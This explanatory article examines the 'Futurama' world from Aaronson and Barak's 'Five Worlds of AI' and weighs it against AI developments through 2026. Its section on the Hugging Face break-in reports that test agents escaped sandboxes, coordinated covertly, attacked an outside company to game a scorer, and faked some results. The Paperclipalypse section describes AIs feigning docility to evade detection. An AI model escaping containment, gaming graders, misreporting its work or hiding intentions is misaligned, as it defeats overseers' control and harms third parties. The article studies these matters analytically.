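# The Futurama Scenario in Aaronson and Barak's "Five Worlds of AI"

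## What is the Futurama scenario, and where does it come from?

Futurama is one of five possible futures of artificial intelligence (AI) that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described in their April 2023 blog post *Five Worlds of AI*. In this future, AI changes life about as much as the scientific, industrial or information revolution did. Machines do many of the tasks that human experts do now, at a small fraction of the cost, and in some fields they outdo every human. They remain tools that people direct towards their own ends, and hardly anyone thinks of them as sentient. People put them to good and bad uses, but humanity gains a great deal overall. In the other four worlds, AI disappoints, leads to a dystopia, runs a utopia itself or causes human extinction.

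### The authors and the post

Aaronson and Barak are complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a given kind of problem. Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, became known for work in quantum computing. In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson (2022) announced a year's leave, starting that June, to work at OpenAI, which released ChatGPT a few months later. The job was to look for theoretical foundations of AI safety and of alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. In April 2023, about two weeks before the post came out, the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023) introduced Aaronson as a visiting scientist at OpenAI. In May 2024, Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the leave, which had stretched to two years, would end that summer, and added in the comments that as a temporary contractor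 he held no equity in the company.

Barak, a Harvard professor, joined OpenAI's technical staff in January 2024, according to his CV. Since autumn 2025 he has divided his time between Harvard and the company, where he works on alignment. Aaronson was already working at OpenAI when the post appeared, the year before Barak joined. Their ties to a leading AI developer are relevant because they describe a world in which AI turns out well, although they do not argue in the post that Futurama is likelier than the other worlds.

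"Five Worlds of AI" appeared on Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized, on 27 April 2023. Its stated aim was to help ground the debate about AI risk by making the assumptions behind each future explicit. Barak's post on his own blog, Windows on Theory, titled *5 worlds of AI*, contained only a few lines and a link, so the discussion took place on Aaronson's blog, in a thread of 147 responses. The joint post is short, and Aaronson and Barak explain much of what they meant only in their replies there.

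### The model: Impagliazzo's five worlds

"Five Worlds of AI" opens with the joke that AI still lags behind the theoretical computer science of the 1990s because nobody has written an essay sorting its possible futures into five worlds with whimsical names. The joke refers to Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), which Barak had long recommended to people. One of his comments prompted *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), an entry on the blog Computational Complexity that summarised each world in a line or so. In 2009 he helped organise a workshop on the subject, where Aaronson met his future wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz.

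Impagliazzo wanted to know how hard the hard computational problems are. Computer scientists write P for the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, and NP for the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. For example, checking a finished sudoku is easy, but filling in an enormous one seems to be hard. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same. Even if they differ, a problem might be hard in its worst cases but easy in almost every case that comes up in practice. That would help engineers but not cryptographers, who need problems that an eavesdropper consistently fails to solve.

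To show what each possible answer would mean, Impagliazzo invented a sequel to the famous story in which a schoolteacher tells the young Carl Friedrich Gauss's class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. In the sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer Grouse can present to the class.

In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or near enough, so Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding one, and Grouse has no hope of stumping him. Programmers only have to specify what the output should look like. Computers can find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write the proof down, and they can learn from examples to do whatever humans can do, including parsing English without being taught grammar. But anyone can break any code, so secrecy is lost, and people can prove who they are only by physical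 means.

Cryptomania is at the other end. In this world, public-key cryptography lets two people agree on a secret while everybody listens. Grouse and a favorite student could talk aloud in class and agree on a problem that they can both answer but Gauss cannot, even though he has heard every word. Secure electronic voting and anonymous digital cash are also possible, at least in principle. Impagliazzo thought this world was the closest to the real one, because nobody had found an efficient way to break the main public-key systems, but he called the existence of such cryptography "fragile at best".

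The other three worlds fall in between. In Heuristica, hard cases exist but are hard to find. In Pessiland, which Impagliazzo considered the worst of all, Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either, so their difficulty is useless. Minicrypt has functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. These are enough for Grouse to win and for people to sign messages electronically, but strangers still can't agree on a secret over a public channel.

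Aaronson and Barak borrowed this form but conceded that a large part of it does not apply to AI. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures. One of them already holds, and the question is "which world have we Platonically always lived in, without knowing it?" The future of AI depends on mathematics too, but also on what people discover, how much computing power they have, and what their societies and laws allow. The AI worlds can therefore mix, and humanity can move from one to another. Futurama might be permanent, or it might last a few decades before another world replaces it.

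"Five Worlds of AI" differs from Impagliazzo's 1995 paper more than Aaronson and Barak acknowledge. They write that, like Impagliazzo, they will not try to be exhaustive, but he held, with some caveats, that his conditions "basically cover all eventualities". He also stated what a mathematician would have to show to establish that we live in each world. For Algorithmica, a fast algorithm for just one of the hardest problems in NP would be enough. No mathematical result could establish that we live in Futurama, because its definition includes the judgment that AI does more good than harm, and two people can accept all the same facts and still disagree about that. The closest parallel in the 1995 paper is a remark about Cryptomania, where the technology allows a great deal of privacy but Impagliazzo expects politics to decide how much of it citizens get.

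### The decision tree

The post opens with a decision tree, in which a few yes-or-no questions lead to the five worlds. The first question is whether AI fizzles. If it does, the tree ends there, with no question about whether the result is good, because the effects are too limited for that to matter much. If it does not, the next question is "Will civilization recognizably continue?" Each answer leads to two worlds, which differ in whether the result is good (readers in the comments quote the wording "Will it be good?").

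| World | Path through the tree | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI fizzles | AI progress stalls and its effects disappoint. |
| Futurama | No fizzle; civilization recognizably continues; good | AI brings a revolution on the scale of earlier technological ones, stays a human tool and is good on balance. |
| AI-Dystopia | No fizzle; civilization recognizably continues; bad | Much the same technology as in Futurama leaves most people worse off. |
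| Singularia | No fizzle; civilization does not recognizably continue; good | Self-improving AIs far beyond humans treat us benevolently. |
| Paperclipalypse | No fizzle; civilization does not recognizably continue; bad | Such AIs cause human extinction, through hostility or indifference. |

Singularia and Paperclipalypse both assume superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Aguirre (2023) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that such systems could replace companies and nations as well as individual people. In both worlds the AIs are also agents, systems that take actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. An agent can also be a tool if a person sets its goal and can call it off, but the post barely covers that case.

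Whether AI remains a tool is central to the written description of Futurama, but none of the questions in the tree diagram is about tools. Under the diagram alone, Futurama includes any future in which AI succeeds, civilization continues and life improves, even if AI systems run a great deal on their own initiative. The written description excludes futures with that much AI initiative. The two definitions match only if AI that is no longer under human direction always either ends civilization as we know it or makes it worse, and Aaronson and Barak do not argue for that.

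The border between Futurama and Singularia is also vague. It depends mostly on the word "recognizably", for which Aaronson and Barak set no threshold. When a commenter insisted that the superintelligent worlds were different in kind, Aaronson replied that all of these are points on a continuum and that "a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively a Singularia". Barak proposed using changes in gross domestic product to distinguish a fizzle, the middle pair of worlds and the extreme pair. This would put a number on the first two questions but would not help with the last. Aaronson also explained that the categories describe how much a hypothetical future differs from the present, so the world of spring 2023 was, by definition, most like AI-Fizzle.

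Aaronson has since changed this scale a little. His February 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, used the same tree but allowed that even if progress fizzled, language models might prove "as transformative as the Internet". In the post, a change comparable to the information revolution was enough for Futurama. In the talk's more ambitious scenario, AI surpasses us as we surpass chimpanzees, never turns on us, and changes human life as much as the last 20,000 years did. Futurama, which would be comparable to another industrial revolution, has no clear place between these two scenarios.

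Still, the tree does what Aaronson and Barak wanted in at least one respect. An early commenter, matt, noticed that one camp of people who worry about AI is really arguing about Futurama versus AI-Dystopia, while another is arguing about Singularia versus Paperclipalypse. Each camp takes its own branch for granted, so matt was not surprised that they do not agree on anything.

Aaronson and Barak attach no probabilities to the worlds. One reader, lewikee, thought this misleading because people who see five options without numbers tend to give each 20%. lewikee argued that without a lot of work on alignment, nearly all the superintelligent futures would end in Paperclipalypse. Aaronson replied that this follows only if one assumes a future AI is a more or less random draw from all possible minds. Without that assumption, he wrote, we simply don't know. The post therefore omits odds partly because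 Aaronson thinks they are unknown.

The list of five worlds is also incomplete. Aaronson and Barak chose extreme cases and thought the truth might be a mixture of them, or something they had not considered. When the physicist John Preskill asked which world was the one where we all become cyborgs, Aaronson named it Cyborgia and said it belonged under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as "heaven, hell, or neither". Though offhand, the remark describes Futurama fairly well as a world that is neither heaven nor hell.

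### The name

*Futurama* is an American animated comedy about a man who wakes up a thousand years from now. Aaronson and Barak do not explain in the post why they chose it, and some readers thought it a poor advertisement for the scenario. One called the show's universe "pretty awful if you take it seriously". Another, JimV, pointed out that Richard Nixon's head rules its Earth and that it has a killer robot Santa at Christmas. JimV recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which wise machines govern, to anyone who wanted a better future.

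Aaronson granted that the show's future might not be great but denied that it was dystopian. Socially, politically and economically, he wrote, "it seems a lot like our current world", with an amusement park on the moon and ranchers on Mars. So the name fits the branch of the tree where civilization recognizably continues, with people living much as before despite astonishing technology. JimV's alternative would have belonged on the other branch, since a society under benevolent machine rule is Singularia. The show's "booze-guzzling robots", also on Aaronson's list of its attractions, fit less well with a scenario in which almost nobody thinks AI is sentient and people feel no more inferior to it than to a fast car.

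## What does Futurama assume, and does AI in late 2026 fit?

Aaronson and Barak describe Futurama in a single paragraph, made up mostly of assumptions about what AI can do, how people regard it and who is to blame when something goes wrong. AI already meets the assumptions about ability, and in mathematics it well exceeds them. The assumptions about attitudes and control fit less well. The most important of these is that AI stays a tool, and Aaronson and Barak give no argument for it.

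### Expert work, conversation and proof

Futurama depends on AI doing expert work cheaply, and sometimes better than people can. The cost has certainly fallen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. The price of getting 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent. Earlier estimates, collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance, so it is much clearer that prices are falling than how fast. Cheap models are also easy to get. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open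 models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

Medical diagnosis is a good example of AI outdoing experts. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compared Microsoft AI's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, where both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. These gaps are big, though specialists might have done better than generalists, and a simulated patient is easier to deal with than a real one.

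AI does less well at expert work that depends on judgment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to study a break-in by AI agents, discussed below, and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had far more records than they could read, so they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI credits in six days to analyse them. They could not have done this in that time without AI, but they found its judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers. They thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

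Aaronson and Barak also assume that AI easily passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a controlled version with five-minute conversations for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, judges took GPT-4o for the human just 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. So by 2025 AI could pass a short Turing test if it was told to act human.

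AI has done far more in proving hard theorems than the post requires. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The result is in Aaronson and Barak's own field, although P versus NP, the question behind Impagliazzo's worlds, is still open. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), Barak described proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as a task that had so far been beyond humanity's collective intelligence. A proof found with AI settled it 17 months later, in November 2026.

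Aaronson and Barak expected people to get used to this, as they got used to losing to computers at chess. That may happen, but a chess engine's victories have little effect outside chess, while refuting a hypothesis also invalidates the results other researchers have built on it.

### Do people think AI is sentient?

In Futurama, only "a few fringe thinkers" treat AI as sentient, and people probably anthropomorphize it less over time, as they did with computers. A commenter using the name AGI Rights complained that the post left out the branch where we treat AI like people and give it rights.

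Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median researcher put the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024 at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. Those estimates fit Futurama, but the medians for 2034 were 25% and 30%. People who give such odds do not regard sentient AI as a fringe idea, even if they doubt it exists yet.

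Some developers have also begun to act on the possibility. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started a research programme on model welfare in 2025. That August it gave some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly for the models' sake, though it said it was deeply uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. Anthropic is a leading developer, and Aaronson and Barak's scenario does not allow for such precautions. There is also little sign that people are anthropomorphizing AI less. In its account of the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI described some agents as having "walked away" from a collective.

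This assumption could fail without making humanity any worse off. It still matters because Aaronson and Barak judge Futurama only by its impact on humanity. If AI systems could suffer, a world that used billions of them as tools might be good for people but bad overall.

### The case for AI remaining a tool

Barak had already argued for something close to the tool assumption five months before the post. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), he and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many creative and technical fields, but deny that this would let it take control. Because humans would have AI too, they compare an AI that pursues long-term goals with humans helped by AIs that pursue only short-term ones, rather than with unaided humans. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with AI engineers and advisers but a human chief executive,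 and doubt that the first would have much of an advantage.

Barak and Edelman define a short-term goal as one whose result people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out, perhaps over years. For humans to lose control, AIs with long-term goals would have to be the only powerful AIs in several key domains, so that any company or country that did without them would fall far behind. Barak and Edelman think this unlikely, mainly because they believe intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but not the weather on a day next year. They also cite Swedish army test scores, in which the chief executives of large companies were about 0.85 standard deviations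 above the mean and doctors about 1.2. If raw cognitive ability were the key to long-term strategy, one would expect the executives to score higher.

Long tasks are also hard to learn. If a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of ruining the attempt, its chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. When p is 1%, this is about 37% for a task of 100 steps but only about 1 in 23,000 for a task of 1,000 steps, so the system would hardly ever get the feedback it needs. Barak and Edelman expected developers to train powerful systems on short tasks instead, and they saw no reason why such training should reliably produce long-term goals. For example, an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to collect high scores later. They argued that it would not do this if its developers had trained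 it to maximise its reward on each task separately.

One reader of the essay objected that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every long-term strategy that people cannot match, because an AI needs only one. Their remark that reinforcement learning (training by reward) had seen very limited success outside games and simple settings is also out of date. Even if they are right, they have not shown that AI stays a tool. The short-term systems they describe include ones that drive cars and trade shares, and an AI that will never take over the world can still do things its owner did not want.

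In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak addresses that gap by assuming that developers can build AIs of any level of intelligence that follow the intent as well as the words of their instructions, and that report faithfully on their reasoning and actions. He argues that such AIs could be "superintelligent tools" because intelligence and obedience are independent qualities. Under this assumption, Futurama does not require AI to stay weak. Barak believes this kind of alignment is achievable, but says he will not defend that belief there.

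He adds that the vast majority of the computing power that runs AI would have to go to systems that obey responsible people, although not every AI would have to be obedient. Defenders would also need an advantage over attackers. He worries less about total failure than about an "uncanny valley", where AI is obedient enough for companies to deploy it and then fails in cases that nobody foresaw. Even a perfectly obedient AI could do harm if the people using it gave it harmful orders. Governments would be unlikely to choose an AI that leaks evidence of illegal spying, or one that refuses to launch a nuclear weapon, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov might have done.

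The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by looking at institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish a system's capabilities from its power. People decide what an AI may do, and it has to prove itself where less is at stake before they trust it with anything important. Businesses have reason to be careful, since a system they cannot control is of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor would also rely on methods that engineers already use in other fields, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the permissions it needs. Their argument assumes that AI cannot acquire power that nobody has given it.

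### Aspden's objection

John Lawrence Aspden, an early commenter on the post, had "real trouble" with both Futurama and AI-Dystopia. He could not imagine intelligent agents being content as tools, and he could easily imagine people turning intelligent tools into agents, so he ruled both worlds out. He could barely imagine AI fizzling, which left Singularia and Paperclipalypse.

Commenters objected most to the part about contentment. Another commenter, JimV, replied to several people that it is a fallacy to attribute motives such as survival to intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, excelled at the game but played only because people had programmed it to. On this view, an intelligent tool has nothing to be discontented about. When a third commenter, Troutwaxer, said that AI had no desires, Mike Stay answered that people were working on giving it some and linked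 to a research paper.

Others have since argued that a safe agent does not need desires that would make it rebel. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the aim is to build systems that follow instructions safely, and that this leaves much more room for error than building one whose long-term goals we would want it to pursue to the limit. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely* adds that developers would not have to specify human values precisely, and could use the AI itself to help keep it aligned as it became smarter. But developers also train their models to get correct answers, and *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* warns that this training could override the instructions at a critical moment.

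Aspden's point that people turn tools into agents has held up much better. The essayist Gwern Branwen had made it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), mostly on economic grounds, since a system that can act is worth more than one that can only advise. By 2026 the leading developers were selling agents and training them to work in teams. That alone does not refute Futurama, because an agent under human direction is still a tool. Aspden's conclusion follows only if agents stop serving the people who run them.

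### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI still sometimes causes harm in Futurama, but Aaronson and Barak assume that the vast majority of these failures come from human negligence or malice. Some systems might be so complex that it would be best to treat them as potential adversaries. Aaronson and Barak want such systems to have an "operating envelope", a set of limits on the damage a system could do even if it were hostile. A common example is the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where developers let an AI act without access to anything important.

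In July 2026, OpenAI was using sandboxes to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped the sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared software service that they had turned into a message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers but expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they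 got the answers.

There is a good case for calling this negligence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and the use of a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI had also left its monitors off for these tests, along with many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. OpenAI made these estimates knowing what to look for, but they suggest that ordinary care would have prevented a great deal of this.

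The operating envelope also failed. An envelope in Aaronson and Barak's sense has to hold even when the system inside behaves as an adversary. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got past it by combining several previously unknown flaws. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The harm was far from catastrophic, but the sandbox was not what limited it. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Other agents went on to gain control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

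Neither failure explains why the agents tried to get out. If a lion escapes because its keeper left the gate open, the keeper is negligent, but that does not make the lion a tool. Once people know that a system needs guarding, they can blame almost anything it does on poor guarding, which makes the assumption that most harm comes from negligence very hard to refute. It is better to ask whether the agents served OpenAI's ends. For those few days they did not, so they were not tools in the sense that Futurama requires. They pursued a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent objected to touching a real company's systems, paused, and carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI describes such actions as ones "that no human directed".

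The agents were trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee who took part in METR's investigation, wrote in a summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some refused to join in. Aspden was right that agents might not keep to the role people gave them, but the cause was closer to the one in the warning about training for correct answers, and discontent played no part. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced it.

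The incident is mixed evidence for Barak and Edelman's argument. The agents pursued their aims for days, not years, so the claim that AI has little advantage in long-term strategy remains untested. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that could help the others cheat, a sacrifice Barak and Edelman had thought unlikely. The sacrifice was often small, since agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had little computing budget left or already considered their own scores lost. OpenAI had also trained some of its models to cooperate, so they had not learned every task in isolation. Still, goals that were short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition were enough to produce a large, coordinated attack.

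The agents took powers that nobody had granted them, which is the most awkward fact for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Their practical advice still looks sound, because much of what OpenAI lacked was the monitoring and tighter permissions they recommend. But the monitoring works by reading a model's reasoning, so it depends on agents not disguising that reasoning. The agents METR studied showed no interest in doing so, but METR found that at least a fifth were interested in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the records contained faked results, all of them small tests.

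OpenAI was probably not unusual. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their own systems had gone rogue too. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes, extended its monitoring and begun training models to stop when a task is impossible. It believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together, but it has no plans to give up teams of agents, which are useful to its customers. This is the hardest part of Aspden's objection to reconcile with Futurama. People keep turning their tools into agents because agents are more useful, and in this case the training that made them useful also seems to have helped them escape.

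## How does Futurama differ from the other four worlds?

Futurama ends if AI stops being a tool. It also does not come about if AI changes society too little, or changes it a great deal but leaves most people worse off. It helps to ask what observations would distinguish each of the other four worlds from Futurama.

### AI-Fizzle

In AI-Fizzle, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. It still replaces some jobs and raises productivity, but it matters less than the industrial or computer revolution. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, which thrilled people at first but decades later had delivered little of what they hoped for. Many would blame politics more than engineering for that, so Aaronson and Barak ask whether AI could also fizzle "by political fiat". There is some pressure in that direction. In *Data Centers*, Collyns (2026) reports "heated opposition" to data centres in the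 United States, although investment in them is still surging.

AI could also fizzle if its costs rise steeply with performance and reliability. People would then remain the cheaper choice for most jobs, and truly valuable AI, like nuclear fusion, would always be a couple of decades away. In the comments, Aaronson added that training data might run out. AI might then only mix and match ideas from the internet, and never make revolutionary scientific discoveries without a new approach.

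The technical reasons to expect AI to fizzle now look weak. AI has proved theorems that nobody had managed to prove, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) finds in OpenAI's latest data that pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, keeps yielding gains. Reliability is harder to achieve but not out of reach. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), Barak cites METR's estimates that GPT-5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take 26 minutes. Both figures were doubling at about the same rate. If they double every six months, as Barak assumes, the 80% figure lags the 50% figure by little more than a year.

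The economic reasons for expecting AI-Fizzle are harder to dismiss. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, adjusted for how intensively firms use them. That measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026. In Feng Difan's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), the economist Jason Furman says that perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to use AI and become much more productive, while most have barely adopted it and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it. AI-Fizzle will be ruled out if the gains spread from that 10% to everyone else, but the comparison with nuclear power will look very apt if they still haven't spread in ten years.

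### AI-Dystopia

AI-Dystopia has much the same technology as Futurama, but governments and companies use it for surveillance on a far greater scale. It destroys jobs in huge numbers while enriching a tiny elite, and it entrenches existing inequalities and biases. Aaronson and Barak also point out that oppressors have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that these people can refuse or subvert them. Futurama depends on AI obeying people, but in AI-Dystopia that obedience is dangerous because it removes this check.

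Aaronson and Barak grant that some people might call a future Futurama and others might call it AI-Dystopia, just as people already disagree about whether today's civilization is a triumph over poverty or a capitalist dystopia. In the comments, Aaronson called AI-Dystopia the most "politically loaded" of the five worlds. He suspected that people who fear it usually think the Bad People already have too much power, but disagree about who the Bad People are. He was answering a reader who had described two opposite versions of it. In one, fake news and deepfakes destroy trust in every authority, and in the other, governments use the fight against misinformation as an excuse to monitor and censor everyone.

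The mass job losses have not happened. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that effects on the labour market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed". Gains in wealth are more uneven. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. People already disagree about the label. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) argues that the boom is not just "of, by and for oligarchs", and thinks that the economist Paul Krugman overlooks the value of new technologies.

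The most important change might not show up in employment figures. The economist Anton Korinek explains on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI can replace more and more labour, a growing share of income will go to owners of capital rather than workers. Aaronson hoped that AI might eventually meet everyone's material needs "as a rounding error", leaving people to their hobbies and vocations. A commenter named Tyson thought it more likely that a few people would own everything and keep any basic income low, so that the rest stayed desperate for work. Tracking labour's share of national income would be one way to see who was right. A political test would be whether a government could still enforce an order that its own soldiers and officials refused to carry out. If it could, Futurama would be in serious trouble even if everyone were rich.

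### Singularia

In Singularia, AI no longer needs data, hardware or energy from humans to grow stronger at an ever-increasing pace. The AIs develop new science and pursue goals in the physical world, and they are to us as we were to *Homo erectus*. They act like benevolent gods and give us unlimited abundance. Aaronson and Barak joke that the AIs may discover that humans need some conflict and put us all in a simulation of Twitter in 2020.

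The usual route to such a world is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI with little human input. Some of this has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic produced these figures by having Claude rate about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records, so they depend on the judgment of the system they describe.

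Barak's essay on economics gives a formula, simplified from the work of the economist Benjamin Jones, that helps interpret such figures. If a fraction ρ of research tasks cannot be automated, and AI makes the rest λ times as productive, then research as a whole becomes 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ) times as productive. This multiple cannot exceed 1/ρ, however good the AI is. If ρ is 0.74, the share of the work that Claude did not lead, the limit is about 1.35.

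The acceleration at Anthropic seems to be larger than that. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. If they are right, AI must also be speeding up a lot of the work that people still lead. Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

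Another, less exciting explanation is that Anthropic's jump in late 2025 may be the same gain that OpenAI had made earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's jump was about the same size.

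A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In their analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. One might expect this if AI had begun to improve itself. But gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary human research all at once. If gw is right, the pace should drop again once OpenAI has caught up.

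AI still depends heavily on people in other respects. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. People also pay for the hardware. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects spending of $10.3 trillion on it, including data centres and power systems, from 2025 to 2032. The sign of Singularia would be progress that keeps accelerating after people stop adding money, data and staff.

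### Paperclipalypse

The AIs of Paperclipalypse are as far beyond us as those of Singularia, but they either oppose human existence or are indifferent to it. Aaronson and Barak compare our fate to the Neanderthals', though in the standard story we die out much faster. An AI with a strong but oddly specific goal, such as maximising the number of paperclips, decides within milliseconds that killing everyone is the best way to achieve it.

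Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill us, objected to this description in the comments. He argued that an AI could have thousands of desires, most of them easy to satisfy, and the result would be the same if the rest involved using up the nearby galaxies and none involved humans living happily. Barak replied that a thousand strong goals are basically the same as one. He also doubted that AIs would be so destructive, because even a very intelligent AI cannot predict the far future and would be wise to preserve humans in case they proved useful. A commenter called Paul answered that a small zoo or a DNA bank would be enough for that, and safer for the AI, since free humans might build a rival. Paul's objection is hard to answer because Barak's reason for preserving some humans isn't a reason to leave them free.

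For a while, Paperclipalypse could look exactly like Futurama. Aaronson and Barak write that if conditions are not ripe, the AIs "pretend to be docile tools" and wait. If an honest tool and a patient impostor would each behave well in 99% of tests, even a thousand instances of good behaviour would not change the odds that the AI is an impostor. Misbehaviour is more informative. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exposed themselves for the sake of a test score, which a patient impostor would not have done, but that is little reassurance about later models.

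Useful evidence has to come from situations where an honest tool and an AI posing as one would act differently, such as when an AI believes nobody is watching and it could win. Researchers might also learn to read an AI's intentions from its internal workings. They cannot watch everything. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them.

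### Can GDP growth tell the worlds apart?

Aaronson conceded that an extreme Futurama is in effect a Singularia, so the border between them is a matter of degree. Barak suggested measuring the degree by GDP. That would require thresholds, but he proposed none and only linked to a graph of past growth in world GDP.

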